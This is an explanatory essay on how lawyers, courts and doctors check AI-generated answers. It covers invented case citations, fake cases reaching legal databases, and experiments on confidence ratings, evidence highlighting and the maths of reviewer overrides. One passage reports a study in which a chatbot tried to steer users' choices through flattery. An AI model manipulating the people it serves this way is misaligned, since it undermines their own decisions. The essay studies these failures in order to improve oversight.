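Opposing lawyers can catch one error and miss others. In a case involving IBSpot.com, the other side's lawyers identified only one nonexistent quotation in their response. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania then asked IBSpot.com's lawyers to explain what it called "readily apparent false citations or quotations". Opposing lawyers also have clients who pay by the hour, so they have little reason to keep looking once they have refuted the brief's argument.

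Lawyers don't always check properly even after a challenge. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made AI errors famous in 2023, the lawyers responded by submitting copies of the decisions they had cited. According to Charlotin, ChatGPT had written those too. The Delaware partner filed a correction the day after his opponent complained, but it mostly removed the quotation marks from the invented passages and left in the false descriptions of the cases. He then told the court that the authorities were real and supported his arguments, as if showing that the cases existed also showed that they supported him.

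If the opponent doesn't point out an error, or does so where the judge is unlikely to see it, the judge has to catch it. In *Lexos* the opponent's complaint was inside a reply brief, and nothing on the court's public list of filings drew attention to it. The judge learned of it several months later, on reaching the motions. When a defendant never appears, the judge has to check alone, and courts may want their own AI tools to help.

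AI errors can also come from the court. In July 2025 two federal trial judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out mistakes. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley made public that October, both judges said that someone on their staff had used AI, ChatGPT in one court and Perplexity in the other, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. A false statement in a ruling is worse than one in a brief, because the parties have to obey the ruling and later courts may rely on it.

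Courts also face the opposite risk of rejecting a sound argument along with its bad citation. One of the *Lexos* citations attributed a Supreme Court sentence about cross-examining experts to the wrong case. The judge agreed that the statement of law was correct. But when Lexos asked to repair the brief, she let it only delete the false material, not add corrected authority. Her decision is understandable because the lawyers had wasted everyone's time, but the client lost the support for a valid point.

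Five days after the plaintiffs' lawyer filed his faulty correction, Will ruled for the plaintiffs on the dispute itself and left the lawyer's conduct for later.

We know about these arguments only because the lawyers left them in their filings. Court records contain thousands of examples of lawyers accepting a wrong answer and almost none of lawyers discarding a right one, but these counts don't show how common each mistake is.

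### How a fake case gets into a legal database

When a judge quotes a false citation, it can end up in legal databases. In *Mata*, the judge attached *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, one of the cases ChatGPT had invented, to his opinion as an example, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis add court opinions as they come out, and both initially included the text of *Varghese* and turned the citations in it into links.

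For a short time, a lawyer who searched either database for the text of the fake case *Varghese* could have found it. Reviewers use these databases as independent evidence of whether a source exists, so a search could have wrongly confirmed that the case was real. Within a few days, both companies removed the text, added disclaimers, and put the case back as an image that no search could read.

Both databases now put a warning at the top of any decision that discusses suspect citations, and don't link those citations. But both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same reference number, so a reader who clicked would land on a genuine decision. Lexis was introducing a change in June 2026 to stop this, and plans to tell readers whether a flagged citation is a made-up case, a false quotation or a misdescribed ruling.

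So far the damage from *Varghese* looks small. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer for AI errors. But the warnings only work if somebody has recognised the citation as false. If a judge unknowingly copies an invented quotation from a brief, the opinion goes into the database with no warning. The next lawyer who looks up the quotation will find it in a real judgment, and would have to trace it back to the original case to discover the problem.

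### People with no professional reviewer

Most people in these case counts are not lawyers. The download Pfefferkorn used to collect her 114 cases contained another 160 American cases in which people had represented themselves. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 64% of its first 100 entries under self-represented people and 18% under lawyers. The tracker includes suspected and disputed incidents, and Lee warns that it can't be used to compare how often the two groups make mistakes.

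*The New Pro Se* (2026) analysed about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards. Based on writing style, it estimated that AI had helped write about 14% of recent complaints in civil rights and similar cases, excluding those on standard forms. The AI-assisted complaints contained more citations than the others, came more often from first-time filers, and were more likely to be dismissed.

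The dismissals are weak evidence that AI harmed anyone's case, because people whose claims are too weak to interest a lawyer may be the ones who turn to a chatbot. Still, a document with more citations needs more checking, and these filers are poorly equipped to do it. Liu and colleagues point out that these filers usually lack access to the commercial databases and often don't know that an AI can invent a case. When they don't check the citations, the opponent and the court have to.

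Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, looked at what such people do before they act. They collected 153 Reddit posts from January 2023 to January 2026 in which people described using AI for their own real legal problems. In 17.3% of the posts, the writer had checked the answer independently, by asking another AI model, consulting an official source or talking to a professional. In 19.6%, the writer asked other Reddit users for their opinion while there was still time to change course, but most posts mentioned neither step.

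Owens and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have checked without mentioning it in their posts, so the true figures may be higher. Some kinds of checking are also more useful than others. Fifteen people asked several AI models the same question, and one of these people described making the models "argue with each other". This may expose an invented case, since two models are unlikely to make up the same one, but it won't expose a change in the law that both have missed.

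When people asked strangers on the legal forums, about two-thirds of the replies discussed the substance of the problem, and sceptical replies far outnumbered supportive ones. Posts on AI forums drew many times more replies, but only about a tenth discussed the substance, and supporters outnumbered sceptics. A person with a faulty answer was therefore likely to get more replies on the AI forums but less likely to be corrected there.

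Owens and colleagues argue that people without legal training can't judge whether an answer is correct, so they judge whether it looks like something a lawyer would write. The same may be true of the people who receive AI-drafted documents. In 77% of the posts, the AI had drafted a document, often a letter that no judge would read. One poster reported that a landlord dropped a fee within minutes of getting a formal letter that cited the law. The letter may have been right about the law, but the landlord probably didn't have time to check.

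## What makes checking more reliable?

Many of the doctors and lawyers described so far open a source only when something looks wrong. The remedy with the most direct evidence builds on this habit by flagging doubtful answers. The other remedies, in descending order of direct evidence, are showing reviewers the evidence for an answer, having them answer before they see the AI's answer, software checks, and finally training and signed certifications. Nearly all of these remedies work least well when the AI's answer leaves something out.

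### Marking doubtful answers

In June 2026, Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues posted the results of a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained planted errors, and this time both groups of physicians received the flawed recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it can be wrong, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, orange or green light.

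The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. In the first trial, physicians given partly flawed advice scored 14 points lower than those given error-free advice. The prompts may offset about half of that loss, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

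Because both groups saw the same advice, the difference between them measures the effect of the prompts. But the researchers tested the reminder and the light together, so we can't tell which one helped. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole gain came from the three with errors, it was about 15 points on those. A red light beside good advice could also have lowered scores on the other three.

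According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the three ratings to set the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but under 100%, and green at 100%.

An average can hide one rater's low confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and two raters are 98% confident in a wrong diagnosis. If the third is 70% confident, the average is about 89% and the light turns red, but if it is 80% confident, the average is 92% and the light is orange. Showing the lowest rating instead would avoid this but produce more false alarms.

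An error that all the raters share is a bigger problem. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which also generated the recommendations. That probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to miss them. In ordinary use the errors are the model's own, and a rater with similar training may miss them too. The light then gives the doctor more reason to trust a wrong answer, so the benefit in practice may be smaller than 7.6 points.

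Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They agreed more often if they came from the same developer, and if they were individually more accurate, so better raters may be less independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other grader's confident errors.

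Adding raters helps much less when they tend to miss the same errors. Suppose three raters each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of errors get past all three. But if 20% of errors fool every rater, and misses are independent on the rest, about 20% get past all three. A fourth or fifth rater would hardly change that figure.

Examining models' internal activity doesn't solve the problem of shared errors either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared the written verdicts of 15 openly available models with signals from their internal activity. Errors in the internal signals were at least as correlated across models as errors in the verdicts, and were harder to detect.

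In the cervical screening example, all three raters might have learned the older guideline, in which case none would flag the three-year interval. A rater might also lower its confidence because the answer leaves out patients with weakened immune systems, but the doctor would see only a colour and a number, which can prompt a closer look but don't show what is missing.

### Showing the evidence

Showing the relevant passage beside each claim gives the reviewer something specific to check. The best test of this approach in law concerns default judgments, which courts grant when the person being sued never responds, so no opponent is there to point out mistakes. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, whose staff review up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases and spend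 about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed corrected papers.

One assistant built by researchers checks each case against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it retrieves the relevant pages, and a language model picks out the quotations and tables that matter. Ordinary software then looks for each quotation and table in the original filing, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards anything it can't find. The model writes its recommendation only after this check, with links to the highlighted passages.

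The researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and had each review 12 real cases with or without the assistant. Across requirements, students with the assistant were correct about 5.3 percentage points more often on average, and they took 26% less time. The gains were largest on requirements where students had to search many pages for a fact. Errors about the balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%, and errors about the last payment and the time limit for suing fell by 47%.

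One requirement was that the plaintiff must not ask for more than the original complaint did. Students with the assistant caught 94% of the 18 defects on this requirement, compared with 61% for students without it, but they also rejected slightly more of the sound requests. Overall accuracy on the requirement hardly changed.

In one trial, students used an AI assistant that gave recommendations with evidence. They caught most of its mistakes, although they sometimes followed a wrong recommendation where students working without AI got the answer right. Because the comparison group had no AI, the trial measured only the combined effect of the recommendations and the evidence. Two other experiments help separate these effects. Irons and colleagues found that people caught far more errors with retrieved passages than with an AI explanation. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which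 highlighting passages in legal complaints cut law students' working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

The assistant guards against several kinds of error. Matching quotations against the source rules out invented ones, and seeing the passage helps the reviewer judge whether it supports the claim. The assistant also catches omissions by flagging any requirement on its list for which it finds no adequate evidence. The students without AI also had this list, which court staff don't normally use, and it may have helped them. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. But lawyers can write such a list only for a task that repeats, not for a new question about, say, a leaking roof.

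A smaller medical study used a similar idea. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), a model extracted facts from the notes of patients with heart failure, following a template written by specialists, and then turned them into a summary with references. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, using the record alone for some patients and both the record and the summary for others. They averaged 9.5 minutes per patient and answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with the summary, compared with 10.3 minutes and 88.1% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

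When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, but for only about half of those about doses of diuretics, which are drugs that remove excess fluid, and 28% of those about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common heart drug. They may have consulted the record more often for these questions because a mistake would do more harm, or because the summary lacked the details. The physicians liked having references, but these were at the bottom of the page, so they asked for links that appear when the cursor is over a claim. The study compared having a summary with not having one, so it can't show how much the references helped.

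Farzi and colleagues' 2026 prototype checks summaries of legal depositions for omissions. A language model lists each important fact in the transcript with its page and line numbers. The software then marks each fact as fully present in the summary, partly present or missing. It also checks the summary's own citations. In one example, a summary described a life insurance policy as worth $10 million, but the cited testimony gave the amount without mentioning life insurance, so the software marked the citation as insufficient.

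With the prototype described by Farzi and colleagues, a lawyer can start from a list of possible gaps in an AI-generated summary instead of rereading thousands of lines. But if the model overlooks an important fact when it makes the list, the software won't report that fact as missing. The summaries and evaluations also came from two models by the same developer, Anthropic, which makes shared errors more likely. The prototype was demonstrated without a user trial, which supports the design as an idea but doesn't establish that lawyers would catch more omissions with it.

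AI explanations can sometimes substitute for evidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that they helped people recover from errors on logic problems from the American law school admission test, but not on visual puzzles. A likely reason is that a logic problem contains everything the reader needs to test the explanation. In a medical or legal search, the reader has to open another document to see the evidence.

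### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, so that the AI's answer can't anchor them. This is one type of cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people stop and think before they decide. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists serve the same purpose.

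*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on what makes checking more reliable. In it, 199 lay people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it.

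| | No AI | AI suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse with wrong advice than with none. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting.

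Overall accuracy barely changed because people also made less use of good advice, as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes. The figures in the table imply that when the AI was right, the share of people who chose the right ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. At those rates, it helps on balance only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time, unless accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

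User acceptance is another problem. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy mental effort. If a hospital required such a design, its busiest doctors might look for a way around it.

A trial with physicians found no clear advantage in answering before seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians difficult written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. But the physicians who saw the analysis first did 8.9 points better on the decisions that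 matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

This doesn't contradict the experiment with meals, because the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial was usually right and the researchers planted no errors. Seeing good advice first does little harm. The trial is therefore better evidence about using right answers than about catching wrong ones. Among clinicians who answered first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* likewise found that physicians rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestion.

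Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. Nearly all the clinicians in both groups said they would use the tool in their daily work, so physicians may dislike this arrangement less than the lay participants did. But the clinicians had volunteered for a study of AI and were probably keener on AI than most.

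The order of work also affected the AI's answers. Clinicians who answered first had to paste their answers into the tool along with the case, and the tool tended to repeat them, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen a clinician's answer, its list contained all three of a comparable clinician's diagnoses only 3% of the time. Doctors are therefore more likely to get an independent second opinion if they leave their own diagnoses out of the prompt.

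Reviewers often can't write their own answer to a search question because they don't know it, but they can list what a good answer would have to cover. The Toronto doctor might write "interval, type of test, exceptions", and the lawyer "time limit, starting point, outer deadline". Someone who has written "exceptions" is more likely to notice when the answer leaves them out. Making a list may be the easiest way to guard against omissions, but this is an inference from these experiments, and a list helps only with things the reviewer knows to ask about.

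### Checks by software and by other AI models

Several products and prototypes check citations automatically, but "citation checking" can mean four different tests.

| What the software does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the citation in a database | Invented cases and articles | Real sources that do not support the claim |
| Searches the source for the quoted words | Invented or altered quotations | Real quotations out of context |
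| Uses a language model to compare the claim with the source | Unsupported citations | Misreadings that the model shares, and outdated law |
| Compares the answer with a list of what it should cover | Omissions that are on the list | Omissions that are not |

The first two tests compare text with text, so they are fast and do not depend on a model's judgement. In *Farris*, a search for the quoted words would have caught the three invented quotations but not the two false accounts of what the courts decided. In the leaking-roof example, the sentence about discovery appears word for word in the ruling and would pass both tests, even though it only summarises the homeowner's argument. A language model given the whole ruling might detect this, but it would still need to search elsewhere to find that the legislature had shortened the time limit.

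Even the simple tests raise false alarms. A database may not contain a recent or unpublished decision, and a typing error can make a real case look invented. A lawyer who deletes every flagged citation will lose some good ones, so a flag should be a reason to look at the source.

False alarms are more common than people expect when errors are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the right ones. It would flag 27 wrong claims and about 48 right ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. But at six minutes per claim, a person could check the 75 flagged claims in under eight hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 100 hours. If the reviewer recognizes 70% of the wrong claims they check, they would catch about 19 errors by checking only the flagged claims and 21 by checking them all.

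The reviewer may even do better with the flagged claims, because more than a third of them are wrong and people miss fewer errors when errors are common. The risk is that nobody reads the other 925 claims, which include the three errors the software missed, and those are likely to be subtle. A firm could check a random sample of the unflagged claims to estimate how many errors get through.

AI models can also review whole answers. Wu and colleagues tested three ways of doing this on the NOHARM cases, using leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first model's answer, or several models answered separately and one of them combined the results.

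Adding a reviewing model could make results worse than a single model's if the team was poorly chosen. The gains depended on a strong final reviewer, probably because a weak one removes good advice or misses bad advice. Review by a different model also worked better than self-review, by an average of 2.6 points on the benchmark's harm-weighted score. This suggests that models from different developers make some different errors, though the studies of shared errors show that they also make many of the same ones.

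A second model can add a missing test or warning, which a citation checker can't do. The NOHARM score penalises omissions heavily, so the higher scores probably reflect fewer omissions. But no physicians took part in this experiment, and in the separate trial with physicians, many left good AI advice out of their plans, so a more complete answer may not help the patient.

Automated review of an answer before a person sees it lowers the tool's error rate, but the human reviewer may get worse at catching the remaining errors because they are rarer. Flagging doubtful claims leaves the errors in place and focuses the reviewer's attention on a smaller set of claims that contains most of them. Software can combine the two methods by showing the reviewer where the models disagreed.

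### Training, warnings and signatures

Training alone isn't enough to make checking reliable. In the first Qazi trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI but still did worse when some of the advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. In the second trial, which required at least 10 hours of training, the reminder and rating together still improved physicians' scores, so training had left errors that timely prompts could prevent.

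Warnings seem to work better during a decision than before it. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 lay people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices, for example with flattery. Without a warning or briefing, people went along with it 71.7% of the time. When a warning appeared during the conversation, this fell to 53.7%. A briefing before the task did not reduce it by a statistically clear amount, although people who got one were somewhat more likely to flag the manipulation.

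People who had to write a response to the live warning were not significantly better at resisting flattery than people who saw no warning. The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it could have missed small effects, and resisting flattery is different from checking a drug dose. Still, the result is a reason to test a simple warning before adding more steps, because the extra effort may distract people from the answer they are supposed to check.

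Training might work better if it included practice at finding errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations and then did a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. Planting errors in such an exercise and revealing them afterwards would also give students feedback they seldom get in practice. A hospital or law firm could run the same exercise with its own staff and measure what share of the errors they catch.

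A signed certification identifies who is responsible, but people can sign it without opening a source. In *Lexos*, five lawyers signed briefs whose citations none of them had checked. Court records show that a general promise of accuracy can become a formality, but they can't show how often having to sign one leads a lawyer to check.

A more specific form would probably help. Lawyers could use it to record who read each authority, which pages they read, and whether those pages support the claim. A lawyer could not complete it honestly without opening the cases, and a second signer would know what the first had checked. In *Lexos*, the lead lawyer would have seen that no one had recorded checking any of the citations.

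Even an honest and complete form covers only the authorities in the document. The lawyer in the leaking-roof example could certify every citation correctly and still leave out the outer deadline. To address that, the form would also have to require the lawyer to report what searches they had run for exceptions and contrary cases, and what they had found.

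## Does human review still help when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer?

Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI overall can still do this by overriding it only when they have good reason to. But this gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers that the reviewer could mistakenly change.

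### The value of an override

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its wrong answers but makes 5% of its right ones wrong. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 wrong ones and introduces errors into 4.5 of the 90 right ones, on average. Accuracy therefore falls from 90% to 89.5%.

With the same reviewer, the result depends on how good the AI is:

| AI accuracy | Points added | Points removed | Net effect |
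|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 4.0 | +4.0 |
| 88.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 95% | 2.0 | 4.75 | −2.75 |
| 99% | 0.4 | 4.95 | −4.55 |

Using the symbols of the residual-error formula, review helps when *d*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *d* now counts only errors that the reviewer replaces with a right answer. At 90% accuracy, the reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong. The reviewer in the example is only eight times as likely, so review lowers accuracy. At 99% accuracy, the ratio has to exceed 99. Telling reviewers to trust the AI more does not fix this by itself, because if *d* and *w* both halve, their ratio stays the same and the loss in accuracy is only halved.

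The experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which people checked facts extracted from news articles, gives some idea of how often reviewers catch wrong answers and reject right ones. People with the full article caught about 74% of wrong answers and rejected 9% of right ones. At those rates, their review would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 11% of the time. People who saw only an AI explanation caught about 40% and rejected 2%, so their review would improve accuracy if the AI were wrong more than about 5% of the time. If the AI were wrong 7% of the time, review would therefore help when people saw only the explanation but hurt when they had the full article, even though they would catch more errors with the article. This assumes that reviewers could correct every error they caught, and that they would behave the same way with a more accurate AI than the one in the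 experiment, which was wrong 30% of the time.

A hospital or law firm could measure the net effect of its own reviewers with fairly little work, because accepting an answer leaves accuracy unchanged and only the overrides need checking. For each override, experts could grade the AI's answer and the reviewer's replacement without knowing which was which, then count how many changes made the answer better and how many made it worse.

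### AI alone against professionals

The widest gap between AI and doctors comes from a Microsoft study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of clinical experts, decides what to ask about the patient, orders tests, and updates its hypotheses as the results come in (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

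MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time on 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Those physicians were generalists working alone in a simulation. In a hospital, a generalist would usually consult specialists on such a baffling case, but the study had no specialist teams. It also did not measure treatment quality or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians.

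The study did not have physicians review the system's answers, but its figures suggest how careful a reviewer would have to be. Suppose the physicians could correct 36% of the system's errors, which is generous because the cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for people too. Those corrections would add about 6 percentage points to accuracy, so review would produce a net gain only if the physicians changed fewer than 7.4% of the system's correct answers to wrong ones.

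In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians real records from 79 patients in Beth Israel's emergency department, showing them the information available at each of three points in the patients' care. Two other physicians, who did not know which diagnoses came from the AI, judged whether each list of diagnoses contained the right one or something very close.

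| Stage of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival at the emergency department | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The study, which *Science* published in April 2026, included 76 emergency cases. The model's lead over the better physician shrank from 11 percentage points on arrival to 4 on admission, when it amounted to only three patients. The physicians may therefore have less to add early on, when information is scarce, than a comparison at admission would suggest.

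The model and the physicians worked from text alone, but a doctor at the bedside can also see and hear the patient. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often less about the exact diagnosis than about where to send a patient and what to do immediately. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), Adam Rodman, a senior author, doubts that the AI would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. Newer models have replaced o1, so the AI's lead over physicians may now be wider on tasks like those in the study.

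A good answer also needs more than a good diagnosis. Brodeur has said that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good (Angelo, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, 2026). In a separate study by Arya Rao and colleagues, models did well at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible alternatives (HealthDay, *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis*, 2026). A reviewer who looked only at the top diagnosis would miss both problems.

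### People and AI together

The broadest evidence on combining people with AI is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The experiments covered many kinds of task and predate today's models, so the result is more useful as a warning about how people use advice than as an estimate of how well people work with current medical or legal tools.

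*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) gives a clear example of human review reducing accuracy. Participants tried to detect deception with advice from a model that was right about 90% of the time, but they were right only 76% of the time. Even if they corrected none of the model's mistakes, they must have overruled it in at least 15% of the cases it got right. People are poor at detecting lies, though, so they had less to contribute than a doctor reading about a familiar disease would.

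*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzes the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. It suggests that lack of practice is part of the problem, since most of the studies did not let people learn from their results. AI explanations were associated with better joint performance in studies where people also found out whether they had been right, and with worse performance in studies where they did not. The studies may have differed in other ways, so this is a reason to test feedback but doesn't prove that it works.

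Two medical trials used the same set of written cases but had very different results. In the first, as Brodeur and colleagues report, median scores were 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians with access to it, and 74% for physicians with conventional resources. In the second, Everett and colleagues required physicians to go through the AI's analysis. These physicians averaged 85% or 82%, depending on whether the AI or the physician went first, compared with 87% for the AI alone. The gap between the AI and the assisted physicians in this trial could be due to chance.

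The newer design probably helped because every physician saw the AI's analysis, whereas those in the first trial could make little or poor use of the chatbot. The second group also had more experience with AI, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the first trial. Neither trial shows that a physician improved the AI's answer. The physicians wrote their own answers with the AI's help, which is a different task from correcting a finished one.

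The best legal comparison is more encouraging. Worledge and colleagues also scored their court assistant, built on GPT-4.1, working alone. It beat unaided law students on all seven legal requirements, by 1 to 9 percentage points. Students using the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven, by 1 to 3 points, and worse on the other by 2. These differences could be due to chance. The meta-analysis would have led one to expect the students to make the assistant's results worse, but overall they did not.

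The likely reason is that the students could compare each recommendation with a highlighted passage, which is much easier than finding the passage in about 55 pages. Each decision was also a choice between "satisfied" and "not satisfied", so rejecting a wrong answer gave the right one. By contrast, a lawyer who rejects a wrong account of the law still has to find the correct one. In the Vals AI test, the AI tools outscored lawyers, but no lawyer reviewed the tools' answers, so the test doesn't show whether review would have helped.

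Another way to use people's judgement is to have them answer without seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When the AI was right, the tiebreakers sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its answer as advice followed it only 34% of the time. Compared with giving advice, the arrangement was 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, it is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. It needs an extra person for every disagreement, and it suits short-answer questions better than treatment plans or legal memos.

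### The case for moving to human on the loop

If reviewing each answer can lower accuracy, a hospital or firm might do better to skip that review and have people monitor the system instead. Angelo reports that an AI system in Utah already prescribes medicine without a physician involved, and that physicians have warned of the risk to patients.

One argument for the change is that people don't have time to review everything. Staff at the Los Angeles court currently spend four minutes on each default-judgment request in debt cases, which adds up to as much as 2,000 hours a year. The research assistants who carefully audited such cases for Worledge and colleagues took 14.1 minutes each, a pace that would require about 7,000 hours a year. A court that can't fund careful reviews gets quick ones that miss serious defects.

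The argument is weaker for the typical question to an answer tool. The doctor who asked about cervical screening is already available to review the answer, has to read it anyway, and knows the patient. Skipping her review saves a few minutes but doesn't relieve a shortage of reviewers.

The other argument, that review lowers accuracy, holds when reviewers fall below the break-even ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues' results make this plausible when the AI is clearly better, but the court experiment shows it doesn't always happen. The argument also depends on reviewers being free to change any answer, and a hospital could instead let them override the AI only for a stated reason, such as a fact about the patient that the tool didn't have.

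Monitoring also has a weakness, because samples rarely contain rare errors. Suppose a firm produces 5,000 AI answers a month, one in 1,000 has a severe error, and a senior lawyer audits 50 of them. The audit would find a severe error about once every 20 months, and in that time about 100 answers with severe errors would have gone out. Audits are much better at finding recurring faults, such as an outdated guideline behind dozens of answers. A doctor who sees one answer at a time would take such a fault for an isolated mistake.

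A compromise is to send people only the answers in which the AI has low confidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions on which it had low confidence, so these were the right questions to review. But people who saw its suggestions adopted 77% of the right ones and 61% of the wrong ones. Seeing the suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right, with no clear gain on the others. A firm can use low confidence to decide which answers need review, but the reviewer may need to work on those questions before seeing the AI's answers.

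### The case for keeping individual review

The best reason to have a person review the AI's answers is that the person may know something the tool doesn't. The comparisons above can't measure this advantage because the people and the AI had the same information. Suppose 3 of the 10 wrong answers in the earlier example are wrong because the query left out a fact, such as the kidney transplant. A reviewer who overrides the AI only for such reasons, corrects 90% of those three errors and spoils 1% of the right answers would add 2.7 points and remove 0.9. That reviewer would raise accuracy by 1.8 points, despite correcting fewer errors than the reviewer who lowered it.

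This advantage will shrink as more tools ask for the facts they need, as MAI-DxO already does.

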